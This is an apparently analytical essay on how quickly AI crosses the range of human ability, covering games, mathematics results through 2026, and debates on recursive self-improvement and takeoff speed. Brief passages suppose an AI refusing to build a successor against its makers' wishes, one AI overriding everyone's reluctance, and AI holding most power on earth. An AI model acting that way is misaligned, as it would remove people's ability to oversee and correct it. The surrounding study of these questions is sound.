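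| Draughts | 1952, able to challenge a respectable amateur | 1994, beat the second-highest-rated player ever | About 40 years; "over 30" in the later summary |
| Go | Before 1987, better than beginners | 2017, beat the top-ranked player | Over 30 years |
| StarCraft, a video game | 1998, able to beat new players | 2018, beat a strong professional | About 20 years |
| Detecting diabetic eye disease | 1996, slightly below eye specialists | 2016, level with eye specialists | 20 years by these dates; AI Impacts gives "around ten" |
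| Recognising objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 2012, better than untrained people | 2015, better than a trained person | 3 years |

Both the start and end dates behind the chess figure are debatable. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its start date from an unsourced chart in a book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. Another chart has a machine above beginner level around 1950, but AI Impacts chose the later date to avoid exaggerating the width of the range. It chose 2006 as the end date because a program called Rybka then had a higher rating than any human had ever had. Many people would pick 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. That would give 40 years, the same figure as on the older page, but winning one match doesn't prove that a program is the stronger player.

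The early evidence for Go is weaker. Programs seldom played in human tournaments, so they had no ratings, and *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) relies on informed guesses by a Go programmer and a Go website. For StarCraft, Korzekwa (2020) takes the starting date from private conversations with people who write StarCraft programs. The upper level for StarCraft is also lower than for chess, since the professional whom DeepMind's AlphaStar beat seems to have finished 13th in that year's championship series. How well AlphaStar compares with people also depends on whether it may give commands faster than a human hand can.

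The eye disease figures cover only a small part of the human range, from nearly expert to expert, because the earliest system was already close to the specialists. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares systems on sensitivity, the share of diseased eyes caught, and specificity, the share of healthy eyes correctly passed. Fourteen specialists averaged 82% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The earliest system, a 1996 program, reached 88.4% and 83.5%, so it missed fewer cases than the specialists but raised more false alarms. Two decades later, in 2016, a Google system reached 97.5% and 93.4%.

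ImageNet is the only task in the table where AI crossed the human range quickly, partly because of who was used to mark the ends of that range. The task is to name the object in a photograph, with five guesses allowed. For AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), five untrained people tried it, and their median accuracy was 81%. The top of the range was a researcher who had practised on a few hundred pictures and got about 95% right. Nobody sorts ImageNet pictures for a living, so the task has no equivalent of a chess champion, whom AI might have taken longer to pass. Image recognition also took more than 14 years to match an untrained person, whereas the first complete chess program seems to have played at beginner level straight away.

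Four of the six tasks are games, which AI Impacts acknowledges as a possible bias. Games are overrepresented partly because they have scores, and players have kept ratings for decades. A task where AI crossed the human range very quickly may leave no such record. Early electronic computers were faster at arithmetic than any human from the start, so there is no record of them gradually overtaking weak and then strong human calculators. AI Impacts hadn't studied arithmetic when it made its list. Game-playing AI was also a small field for most of this period, with a few programmers working on each game, and a larger effort might have crossed the human range sooner.

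### Mathematics from 2023 to 2026

Mathematics is a more useful case than any game, because it is a form of research and because AI crossed most of the range with the methods in use today. According to *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026), people in 2023 were still mocking the leading language models because they couldn't multiply numbers reliably. Most adults could not solve any of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, but in July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of them, which met the gold-medal standard.

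Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes how mathematicians used such models over the following months. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu of the University of California, Los Angeles asked ChatGPT about an optimisation method from 1983. Nobody had been able to prove that the method would always settle on the right answer. ChatGPT kept producing wrong proofs with useful parts. Ryu checked each attempt, kept what was correct and fed it back. He had a proof of a simplified version after about 12 hours of work, and the full result a few days later. At this stage the model worked quickly, but an expert had to check its output.

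In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants one week to have AI solve ten research questions that were unlikely to be in the models' training data. The models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. Quanta compares the Olympiad result to entering an ambitious university mathematics course and First Proof to finishing graduate school. The models made that progress in seven months, while people usually need eight years or more.

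After that the results went beyond what a good graduate student could do. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), the significant contributions that AI had made autonomously by July included work on the unit distance problem, a famous question about how often points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 1 August, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, OpenAI published ten results on long-standing problems, which one of its models could have found for about $2,000 in total. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples, so most were general proofs.

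On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians used several checkers to confirm that every step is valid.

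AI went from unreliable multiplication to proving the Riemann hypothesis in about three and a half years, and from the level of the best school students to that proof in only 16 months. Chess took 49 years. The model in the October release made no progress on about nine tenths of its problems, but this hardly counts against it, because mathematicians had not solved them either. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a less clear measure of AI alone, since a professional mathematician worked on it with Claude. These mathematical results all settle questions that somebody had already asked, so they don't show how AI compares with the best mathematicians at deciding what to ask or inventing new theories.

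AI also progressed through the range of human ability differently from a student. Johannes Schmitt, a mathematician in Zurich, told Quanta that virtually nobody with mathematical training would make so many basic errors while also having subtle, original and correct ideas. This is roughly what one would expect if Alexander's explanation about uneven skills is right.

The human range in mathematics may be wide even though AI crossed it quickly. Companies spent enormous sums in these years on computing for general models, whose many other uses helped justify the expense, and this spending could have made AI improve fast enough to cross a wide range in a short time. For this reason, some forecasters prefer to count how many standard deviations of human ability AI gains with each tenfold increase in compute, which depends less on how fast companies are spending.

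### A measured crossing in technical subjects

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise on the Rosetta Stone* measures when the best AI models reached the level of different groups of people in several technical subjects. It uses a method from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind that puts AI models and tests on one scale of difficulty, even if no single model has taken all the tests. The Lab added groups of people to the scale by treating each group as another model.

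| Group | Score | Date when AI reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | December 2022 |
| Skilled generalist (advanced education in another subject) | 1.54 | February 2024 |
| Domain expert (doctoral level in the subject) | 2.54 | May 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | October 2027 (projected) |

On this scale, an expert is about two points above an average person, and a top performer is about two points above an expert, so a system that has just matched a typical expert is only halfway from the average person to the best. The scale is also more useful to a forecaster than brain anatomy, because it measures distance by how difficult the tests are for AI systems. Going from average to top performance would take just under five years, which is a tenth of the time it took in chess but much longer than a drawing with Einstein right beside the village idiot would suggest.

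The human scores in the table are much less certain than they look. Most groups have results from only two to four tests. On the hardest problems in one mathematics test, the score for skilled generalists comes from one computer science student, who got 40%, and the score for top performers comes from one person with three Olympiad gold medals, who got 90%. The Lab also left out eight tests, mostly of common sense, that are easy for people and hard for AI. When it put them back, the average human scored higher than the domain experts, because average people had mostly taken the common-sense tests and experts had mostly taken the hard scientific ones.

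The projected date for top performers assumes that progress continues in a straight line from models up to GPT-5, the strongest in the Lab's data. About a year before that date, AI was already answering mathematical questions that the best humans had failed to answer. The Lab warns that an AI that scores like an expert on such tests can't necessarily do an expert's job, which involves longer and less clearly defined work.

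### Yudkowsky's concession and the role of imitation

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the biggest lesson of recent years was that the chart showing a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein was completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the gap, "at least partially out of youthful idealism". But he said the gap was still less than 7% of AI's 75-year history, or about five years, and that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won a bet against peers who disagreed with him on the subject.

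This confused some readers, who had always thought the drawing was about how much room there is above Einstein, and nothing language models had done so far was evidence against that. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the time it takes to get from an apparent village idiot to an apparent Einstein. He had therefore given up his claim about speed but still held that there is a lot of room above Einstein. Five years is short compared with the history of AI, but far longer than the weeks or hours in which he had once expected AI to far surpass humanity.

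One defence of the original picture is that language models crossed the range slowly because of how they learn. Training a model from scratch to predict text that people have written takes it to something like an ordinary human level within months, since the internet is full of ordinary people's writing. There is much less text by the best thinkers, and it usually leaves out how they arrived at their ideas. Progress beyond the ordinary level therefore depends on how fast researchers find new data and new training methods. On this view, an AI that learned in some other way might still go from the village idiot to Einstein very quickly.

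If imitation were the whole explanation, progress should have slowed visibly once models had learned what they could from ordinary text, but critics of the defence reply that it did not. Time horizons, for example, kept growing at least as fast after companies stopped relying mainly on more training text to improve models. AI's progress in mathematics fits the defence better. A computer can often check whether an answer or a proof is correct, so a model can learn from its own successful attempts without examples from a better mathematician, and AI went from school problems to famous open ones in 16 months. Chess, however, counts against imitation as a general explanation. For decades, chess programs searched through possible moves instead of copying human games, and they still needed about half a century to cross the range of human ability.

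Another defence is that AI had not yet reached the village idiot's level in 2025, so the crossing that the drawing describes had not begun. Models knew far more than any person, which may have hidden how weak they were at reasoning about unfamiliar things or learning from a few examples. This defence has some merit, since the same models that passed expert examinations could not hold down most jobs. But anyone who uses it should specify in advance what an AI at the village idiot's level could do, because otherwise no slow crossing could count against the picture.

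The time AI takes to cross the human range also depends on where one starts measuring. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and within hours it went from random moves to a level no human has reached. Its training therefore took it across the human range in less than a day. Counting from the first chess programs, however, the crossing took half a century, because people needed that long to find good methods and build fast enough computers. The longer measure matters more for self-improvement, since an AI designing a better successor has to find a method that nobody has found yet. One cannot infer from the width of the human range whether AI can find such methods much faster than people have.

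## From slightly above human level to far above it: the argument premise by premise

The claim that AI would soon find such methods for itself rests on a series of assumptions. Chalmers set them out as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. His version has three premises, but the last contains several assumptions that critics attack separately. Written out in full, the argument is:

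1. People will build an AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
2. They will be able to extend the method that produced it, and this will give them an AI more intelligent than any human.
3. That AI will be better than its designers at designing AI, so it will be able to design a better system than they could.
4. Each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis.
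5. Nothing stops people or machines from using this ability.

If all five premises hold, there will be a series of ever more intelligent systems, and eventually one of them will be superintelligent. Chalmers allowed centuries for the first premise and decades for each later step, although he thought "within years" would also be reasonable for those. A reader could therefore accept the whole argument and still doubt that superintelligence would follow human-level AI within weeks or months.

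### Building an equal and extending the method

Chalmers gives two main reasons to expect AI as intelligent as an average person. The brain is a kind of machine, so scientists should eventually be able to simulate one closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. And evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should manage it faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom found a weakness in the argument from evolution. Even if intelligence evolves on hardly any planets, anyone who wonders about this must live on one where it did, so human existence doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. In a later reply to commentators, Chalmers relied mainly on the argument from brain simulation.

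Some skeptics of an intelligence explosion accept this premise. The Australian AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, expected AI to surpass human intelligence within 30 or 40 years but thought runaway growth was improbable.

The next premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence every day, but it isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Simulating a brain has the same drawback, because a perfect simulation of an ordinary brain is only as intelligent as the original. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible, because once it had produced a human-level AI, people would probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm and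 extend the training.

Walsh asked why this should happen soon. Learning algorithms often reach a point on a task where further tuning doesn't help. He also observed that the recent gains in deep learning had come largely from more data and bigger networks, not from algorithms improving themselves. But adding data and enlarging networks also extends a method, and companies kept doing it for years. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab estimates that the best models later went from the average human's level to a domain expert's in about two and a half years. The evidence since 2016 therefore favours Chalmers on this premise, at least in subjects where tests can measure progress.

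In this part of the argument, people build an AI of average human intelligence and then improve it until it surpasses the most intelligent human. The AI doesn't need to help improve itself, so this improvement takes as long as human engineers need.

The popular version leaves this stage out. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, described that version in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". It starts with a "seed AI" that slightly surpasses human abilities and begins to design better AIs. Yudkowsky, who had coined the term "seed AI" in 1998, answered for his research institute, MIRI, in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), and agreed that this was more or less what he had meant. In this version, a machine slightly above human level does the work that Chalmers left to people, and whether it could do so depends on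 which humans it surpasses.

### One machine in a company of a thousand

Walsh asks whether the machine has to exceed the average human or the most intelligent human ever. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers and every year produces a new model that is among the most capable in the world. It now acquires a single machine that works at human speed.

If the machine is as intelligent as an adult at the 60th percentile, who has an IQ of about 104, it can't do AI research, so the next model arrives no sooner.

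Now suppose the machine equals the company's best researcher, who gets as much done as ten typical colleagues. The machine raises the company's total research by about 1%. If progress is proportional to research, the next model arrives less than four days early.

If the best researcher does the work of ten typical colleagues, a machine that is, say, 10% better does the work of eleven. This brings the next model forward by another eight or nine hours. Passing the best human therefore makes almost no difference to the pace, although the machine is supposed to take over at that point.

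The difficulty lies in the words "better than its designers". A thousand people designed the frontier model, with the help of everything their field had published. The argument works only if the machine is better than all of them together, which doesn't follow from its being better than each of them. The company could run many copies of the machine to outperform the whole group, but then the argument depends on the number of copies and their speed as well as on intelligence.

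The example assumes that researchers' contributions simply add up. It would be misleading if a machine slightly better than the best researcher had ideas that the other thousand people would never have. J. Storrs Hall (*Self-improving AI*, 2007) notes that people generally think Newton and Einstein saw things that ordinary people could not have seen, however long they took. One such idea about how to train models could be worth far more than four days. But the company already employs its best researcher, who has not set off an intelligence explosion, and a second researcher of about the same ability seems unlikely to do so either.

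### Whether civilisations or individuals build AI

Chollet went further and denied that any single system could design something more intelligent than itself. He argued that no individual human can do this, but that civilisation can, and may eventually produce superhuman AI using the books, mathematics, computers and internet that billions of people have built up over thousands of years. In his view, a single superhuman AI would be just as unable as a single person to build something greater than itself. It would contribute to civilisation, as people do, and civilisation would use it to keep improving AI.

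Yudkowsky replied that if this were a general rule, no single system could get much further than civilisation on any problem, which is false for chess and Go. People had accumulated knowledge of Go for centuries. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from scratch and surpassed that knowledge after three days of playing against itself. Groups of people also combine their abilities poorly. Garry Kasparov won a game of chess against thousands of people who discussed their moves on an online forum, guided by four chess masters. A machine might therefore outdo a thousand researchers without having a thousand times the brainpower of one. Yudkowsky concludes that Chollet needs to explain why building AI should be different from playing Go.

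Chollet could point to two differences. AlphaGo Zero became very good at Go, but it didn't design a better Go program. A team at DeepMind designed AlphaGo Zero using decades of other people's research, which is roughly what Chollet's theory predicts. Also, every game of Go ends with a clear result, so a computer can easily learn from millions of games, but researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new training method is better. The Go example refutes the general rule, but it doesn't show that one machine could replace a research field.

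Chollet's other evidence was that people with exceptionally high IQs don't have proportionally more power. If intelligence were enough to solve any problem, he argued, they would already be solving the major unsolved ones. Yudkowsky answered that all humans have brains of nearly the same size and design, so the differences between them don't limit what other designs could do. The cleverest chimpanzees never built rockets, but nobody could have inferred from this that humans wouldn't.

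This answer is good for the kind of machine Yudkowsky had in mind, with a hundred times the brainpower of a genius, but poor for a machine only slightly more intelligent than a genius, because geniuses are the closest comparison to it. Geniuses have sometimes transformed a science, but none has started a process in which each discovery made the next genius more intelligent.

### Whether human level is a threshold

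Even a machine that equalled all its designers together might never improve on itself, because, as Hall points out, being able to build one's equal doesn't imply being able to improve without limit. If human researchers create an AI exactly as good as they are, it can create another as good as itself, and so on for ever, without any improvement.

In Chalmers's notation, *G*(*x*) is how good *x* is at AI research, where *x* can be a person, a company or a machine. *G*′(*x*) is the skill of the best AI researcher that *x* can build. In Hall's example, *G*′(*x*) = *G*(*x*), but an explosion requires *G*′(*x*) > *G*(*x*) to hold for one new system after another.

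The idea that there is a threshold between the two cases goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) recounts his view that automata below some critical size could make only inferior automata, while larger ones could make automata more complex than themselves. Nobody knows where that threshold lies for intelligence. Some researchers think a machine would have to be well above human level to start the process, in which case people would need such a machine in order to build one.

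Walsh allows that there may be a threshold somewhere, but sees no reason why it should be at human level. Copernicus showed that the universe doesn't revolve around the earth, and Darwin showed that humans differ little from apes, so Walsh distrusts any theory that gives human intelligence a special place. Believers in the explosion reply that humans are special because they alone can design new intelligence. Walsh answers that this assumes what they are trying to prove, that humans are intelligent enough to build a machine that can start the process.

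*The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives another reason to think human level is special. According to the Church-Turing thesis, a person with unlimited time and paper can compute exactly what a universal computer can. Human intelligence would then belong to the most powerful class of ordinary computing systems. But a cheap phone with enough memory also belongs to that class, as does a person who follows written rules without understanding them, so belonging to it doesn't make a system good at AI research.

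Yampolskiy also mentions a reason to think that human-level intelligence may be too low for self-improvement. People can read their own "source code", their DNA, but they don't understand how it produces their intelligence, and improving it would be harder still. The neural engineer Igor Aleksander similarly argued that designing a more intelligent system requires complete knowledge of one's own mind. Chalmers replied that designers don't need to understand themselves first, because they can use machine learning or artificial evolution to find designs that differ from the human one. Progress in language models supports his reply, since engineers have made them much better without fully understanding how either the models or their own brains work.

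Hall looked for the threshold by asking what can keep learning without limit, a capacity he calls "universality". Chimpanzees lack it, since they will never create even a chimpanzee-level AI. So did the self-improving programs of his time, which all eventually stopped improving. His best example of a system that has it is the scientific community. Individual scientists forget things, grow old and become attached to their theories, but there seems to be no limit to what science as a whole can learn.

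Hall suggests that the average person may be just below the threshold. He says a research scientist needs an IQ of about 140, and that about 1% of people become scientists or engineers. These figures are rough, since only about 0.4% of people score 140 or more, and Hall himself says IQ tests don't measure the ability to innovate. Based on them, he asks whether a very fast AI with an IQ of 100 would just get a lot of work done, while an equally fast one with an IQ of 140 or 200 would keep improving itself. He concludes that unlimited self-improvement needs a community of AIs at the level of research scientists, so it will start more slowly than some people fear.

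Hall expected a slow start partly because he predicted that the first human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That prediction now looks wrong. By late 2026, AI could write software at expert level but still failed several tests of general human-level ability. Its skill at AI research may likewise exceed its general ability, which makes general human-level ability a poor warning sign of rapid self-improvement.

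### The proportionality thesis

Suppose that a company and its machines do manage to build a better AI researcher than themselves. For the sequence to continue, the new system has to be able to build something better again. Chalmers's proportionality thesis says that it can, because a better researcher builds correspondingly better successors. In his notation, for any two systems *a* and *b* in the sequence, where *a* is the better researcher:

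*G*′(*a*) / *G*′(*b*) ≥ *G*(*a*) / *G*(*b*)

If *a* is 10% better than *b* at AI research, the best successor *a* can build is at least 10% better than the best *b* can build.

The rest follows by repetition. Call the original human designers AI₀, and suppose that the best system they can build, AI₁, is *δ* times as good as they are, where *δ* is greater than 1. Since AI₁ is *δ* times as good as AI₀, its best successor must be at least *δ* times as good as AI₀'s best successor, which is AI₁ itself. So AI₂ can be *δ* times as good as AI₁, AI₃ can be *δ* times as good as AI₂, and after *n* generations:

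*G*(AI*ₙ*) ≥ *δⁿ* × *G*(AI₀)

Starting slightly above human level is enough for the argument, because any *δ* above 1 will eventually produce a system as far beyond humans as one likes. But the size of *δ* greatly affects how long this takes. The table shows how many generations it takes to become 100 times as good as the human designers, and how long that would be if each generation took six months.

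| Gain per generation | Generations needed | Time at six months each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 463 | about 230 years |
| 10% | 49 | about 25 years |
| 100% | 7 | 3½ years |

The company gained about 1% from a machine equal to its best researcher. So even if every premise is true, a machine slightly above human level won't necessarily improve itself rapidly. Rapid improvement requires each generation to be much better than the last, or to take much less time to develop. Chalmers knew that his premises alone didn't settle the timing, so he also argued that the later steps would come soon because the machines would run on much faster hardware than the brain.

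Since *G* measures only skill at AI research, Chalmers needs an extra premise to conclude anything about other abilities. He assumes only that a large enough increase in *G* will eventually produce any given increase in another ability, such as skill at medicine. He thinks this is plausible for many abilities, because a system that lacks a skill may still be able to build one that has it. The premise may not hold for everything people care about, and he gives wisdom as a doubtful case.

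### Arguments for and against proportionality

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. He says the difference between them was small on the scale of all possible minds, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing of importance. Small gains in a designer's ability may therefore lead to large gains in what the designer can produce.

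The example also suggests that proportionality fails within the human range. A person at the 60th percentile is no better at designing computers than a person at the 50th, since neither can design one. Ability to design seems to stay near zero for most of the range and then rise steeply near the top. Chalmers needs the thesis to hold only from the top of the human range upwards. It could still hold there, but there is no direct evidence either way.

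Whether growth in intelligence looks explosive or steady also depends on the scale. If a measure of intelligence doubles with every generation, its logarithm rises by the same amount each time. Walsh raises this as a quibble about the idea of exponential growth in intelligence. Chalmers accepts that his argument will fail on some scales, and asks for one that fits people's ordinary sense of what counts as much more intelligent. The problem is smaller for skill at AI research, measured by its effect on the pace of progress.

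The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that the improvements may keep shrinking, so their total may never pass some limit. Chalmers replied that his argument rules this out, because he counts a system as the next in the sequence only if it is better than its maker by at least a fixed amount. The reply is logically correct, but a definition can't guarantee that anyone will be able to build such a system. Chalmers accepts that the real question is whether anyone can, and says his argument's success may largely depend on it. He was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

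Gains that keep shrinking can still add up to an unlimited total. Yampolskiy gives the example of the series 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ and so on, which eventually exceeds any number, but so slowly that it takes more than 12,000 terms to pass 10. A process like this would have no upper limit, but it would be too slow to call an explosion. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* presents a critique by the philosopher David Thorstad, who thinks the case for the thesis is not particularly strong, partly because exponential improvements in hardware have brought much smaller gains in performance.

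A teacher in an audience at Berkeley offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. In the parody, a superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers. Since teachers also teach teachers, a superteacher could produce even better ones, and a "teaching explosion" would unquestionably follow. Yet people have trained teachers for a very long time without such an explosion. Chalmers suggests that we may not know how to train a superteacher, and that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who teach 10% better. The capacity of pupils' brains would also eventually set a limit.

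An AI designer can escape this last limit by giving the next system a larger or better "brain", while teachers have to work with the pupils they have. The other two objections also apply to AI. A team may be excellent at AI research and still not know how to produce a better team, and a better team may produce a successor only slightly better than itself.

### Whether humans already have most of what matters

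Many people believe that AI could far surpass humans because humans far surpass other animals. The online essay *How Smart Are Humans?* questions this comparison. Suppose humans are only about one and a half times as intelligent as other primates, but they alone can use complex language. Language lets each generation build on what earlier ones learned, which might be enough to explain why people have gone to space and chimpanzees have not. If so, most of the human advantage came from a single step that AI can't repeat, since it already has language. AI might then reach the level of human geniuses without going far beyond it.

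Hall reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. If humans have already passed the threshold of universality, they could in principle learn anything a machine could learn, given enough time. Machines might be faster and hold more knowledge, but no further threshold would make their ideas permanently impossible for humans to understand.

A reader of *How Smart Are Humans?* replied that language is a primitive way to pass on knowledge. A master needs many years to train a student, and most students never become as good. A company can copy an AI that has mastered a subject without losing any of its skill, so AI may be able to repeat the gain that language brought, on a larger scale. The essay's author agreed that AI would have this advantage and would probably end up with most of the power on earth, but thought this would be easier to control than a single incomprehensible mind, because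 people could limit the number of copies, their computing power and their contact with each other.

The author had argued that AI can improve greatly on fixed hardware only if the first human-level systems use methods far from the best possible. In another reply, a reader thought they very likely would, because humans began doing AI research so recently and do it so badly. The reader's example was ReLU, a simple function that replaces negative numbers with zero. A paper in *Nature* explained in 2000 why this was useful in neural networks, but researchers ignored the function for about a decade, rediscovered it around 2010 and were using it almost everywhere by 2015. An AI that had read every old paper and tried the neglected ideas might make rapid progress at first.

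The author answered that any system with limited computing power has to ignore most of the available information, so even an excellent AI would miss things that look obvious afterwards. Both may be right. The history of ReLU suggests that a better researcher could find easy gains, which would support the proportionality thesis for the first few generations, but it doesn't show how many generations those gains would last.

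### What could stop the sequence

Chalmers uses the word "defeater" for anything that prevents people or machines from using their ability to build more intelligent systems. A nuclear war or a shortage of energy or money could do this. People might also decide the process is too dangerous and ban it, or an AI might see that building its successor is not in its interest. Chalmers thought such motives were more likely to stop an explosion than any limit on intelligence, though he was far from sure that anything would.

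When Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent such research, because a foreign power would then be more likely to get there first. Chalmers also considered whether a single AI that strongly wanted to build better AIs could overcome everyone else's reluctance. He thought it might if it were the first system to surpass humans, but that other such systems could hold it back if they already existed.

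The argument's conclusion is therefore only that superintelligence will come if nothing prevents it. People who expect a ban to succeed can accept every other premise. A slow process would leave much more time to agree on a ban.

### A loop without a starting point

The premises so far describe a process that begins when a machine passes some level. Chalmers noticed that it doesn't have to begin that way, since a system well below human level could in principle start the process if it were good enough at improving AI. In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) used a similar idea to argue for a different picture of the future. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself, so before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, somebody will have built one that is mediocre at it, and that AI will already have made research faster.

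Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling would be extraordinary by past standards. He expects AI to change the world before superintelligence exists, and progress to be very fast already by the time AI systems surpass humans.

In a simple model of this process, AI does a share *f* of the work of AI research in almost no time, and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then goes 1 / (1 − *f*) times as fast as it did without AI. It is about 1.1 times as fast when AI does 10% of the work, twice as fast at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes a similar progression, in which early systems such as the programming model Codex speed up AI research a little, later ones speed it up more, and systems near human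 level do the vast majority of the work.

In this model, even the first useful programming assistant makes the next one arrive slightly sooner, so there is no threshold at which self-improvement begins. The last part of automation could still feel sudden, because in the model going from 98% of the work to 99% doubles the speed of research, while going from 10% to 11% hardly changes it. The model leaves out experiments that take a fixed amount of time, and including them would make the increase smaller.

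Yudkowsky rejects Christiano's picture because small differences can have very large effects in a process that feeds on itself. In a nuclear chain reaction, neutrons release further neutrons. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 in the next generation, the reaction dies out, but if they lead to 1,001, it keeps growing, so two nearly identical reactors can behave very differently. Similarly, an AI that is mediocre at self-improvement might achieve very little, while a slightly better one might start an intelligence explosion.

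The comparison also depends on how long a generation lasts. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 1,001 in the next generation, the reaction takes about 700 generations to double. Neutrons go through 700 generations very quickly, but if each generation were a new AI model that took six months to build, doubling would take about 350 years. At that pace, nobody would notice AI crossing the critical point by a small margin. For the change to be sudden, AI would have to cross it by a large margin or have much shorter generations.

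Yudkowsky's other main example is the evolution of humans. Chimpanzees have most of the same brain structures as humans but less than a tenth of the human effect on the world. A few changes to a chimpanzee-like brain seem to have produced a mind that could learn physics as well as toolmaking, and a similar discovery could make AI suddenly much more capable. Christiano replies that evolution selected for survival and offspring, not for skill at technology, so an ability that mattered greatly for technology could stay undeveloped for a long time and then appear quickly. AI companies are trying to make their systems useful, so they will develop any such ability as soon as it starts to help.

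Language models have so far behaved more as Christiano expected. They wrote mediocre code, and saved programmers some time, before they could do a programmer's job. A different kind of AI may not follow this pattern. *Foom and Doom 1* discusses the possibility of a future method that doesn't rely on imitating people, where making an AI useful at all would be only slightly easier than making it superintelligent. Weak versions would then do little to speed up research, and there would be almost no warning. One objection is that developers could train such a system partly by imitation, or combine it with language models, because that would make it work better. It would then become useful earlier, and the change would be more gradual.

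## Many fast copies of one human-level system

One machine equal to the best researcher in a company of a thousand brings the next model forward by less than four days. The main reply is that the company would run many copies of the machine. A trained model is a file, so the company can run as many copies as its chips allow. If researchers' contributions simply add up, a thousand copies would do the work of ten thousand typical researchers and, together with the existing staff, make research eleven times as fast.

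Human researchers take more than twenty years to raise and educate, and each has to learn everything from the beginning. Genewein and colleagues point out that a company can copy an AI together with its memory, so a new copy starts with whatever the original had learned. When further training makes the model better at finding bugs, the company can upgrade every copy overnight by replacing the model file. What a copy learns on the job spreads less easily. As long as models keep no lasting memory of their work, a copy that finds out that an experiment is a waste of time helps the others only if it leaves them a note or the company trains the next version on its records.

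An AI can also take on extra hardware, which a brain cannot do. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) compares the growth of brain capacity with that of computing power. Over about five million years, human ancestors evolved six times the prefrontal brain capacity expected of a primate. Computing power that doubles every 18 months grows sixfold in 3.9 years.

### Speed, numbers and quality

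In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom named three kinds of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation in many fields. A quality superintelligence, as the EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines it, is at least as fast as a typical human mind and "qualitatively much more intelligent". It can do things that people in practice cannot, much as people can do things that chimpanzees cannot.

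Making more copies of a human-level system and running them on faster chips does not make any copy more intelligent. A company could therefore have a system that is both a speed superintelligence and a collective superintelligence, even if no copy ever produces a better idea than a good human researcher could.

Making a system faster is usually more useful than running more copies of it. In *Superintelligence 5* (2014), a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, Katja Grace gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person who works ten times as fast finds it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once find it only a little sooner than one. A group has to divide the work and spend time communicating, and some work can't be divided. Groups often combine different kinds of knowledge, but Grace notes that one fast mind could also try different approaches in turn.

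Bostrom thought that each of these forms could eventually create the others. This matters for self-improvement because many fast researchers of ordinary quality would have to produce a model of higher quality. There is some reason to think they could, since AI companies have built a long series of better models with human staff who did not become more intelligent. More researchers of the same kind, working faster, should be able to produce the next models sooner, unless those models require ideas that researchers of this quality can't have.

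### The million-researcher calculation

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, worked through an example in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025). It begins when AI has fully automated AI research at a company, so that progress would slow by less than 5% if all but five or ten of the people stopped working on it. Greenblatt guesses that the company could then run 20,000 copies in parallel, each at 50 times human speed and each roughly as good as the tenth-best human AI researcher:

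20,000 × 50 = 1,000,000

The company would have the equivalent of a million researchers who are nearly the best in the world. Each copy would do a year's work in about a week. The 50 is itself a product of four factors:

| Factor | Reason | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Copies work at all hours without getting tired | Simple arithmetic: a week has 168 hours, three times a 56-hour working week |
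| 5 | Copies think and write faster | A guess, which depends on the model and the chips |
| 2 | Copies coordinate better than people | A guess |
| 2 | Copies can use more computing on hard steps and a smaller, faster model on easy ones | A guess |

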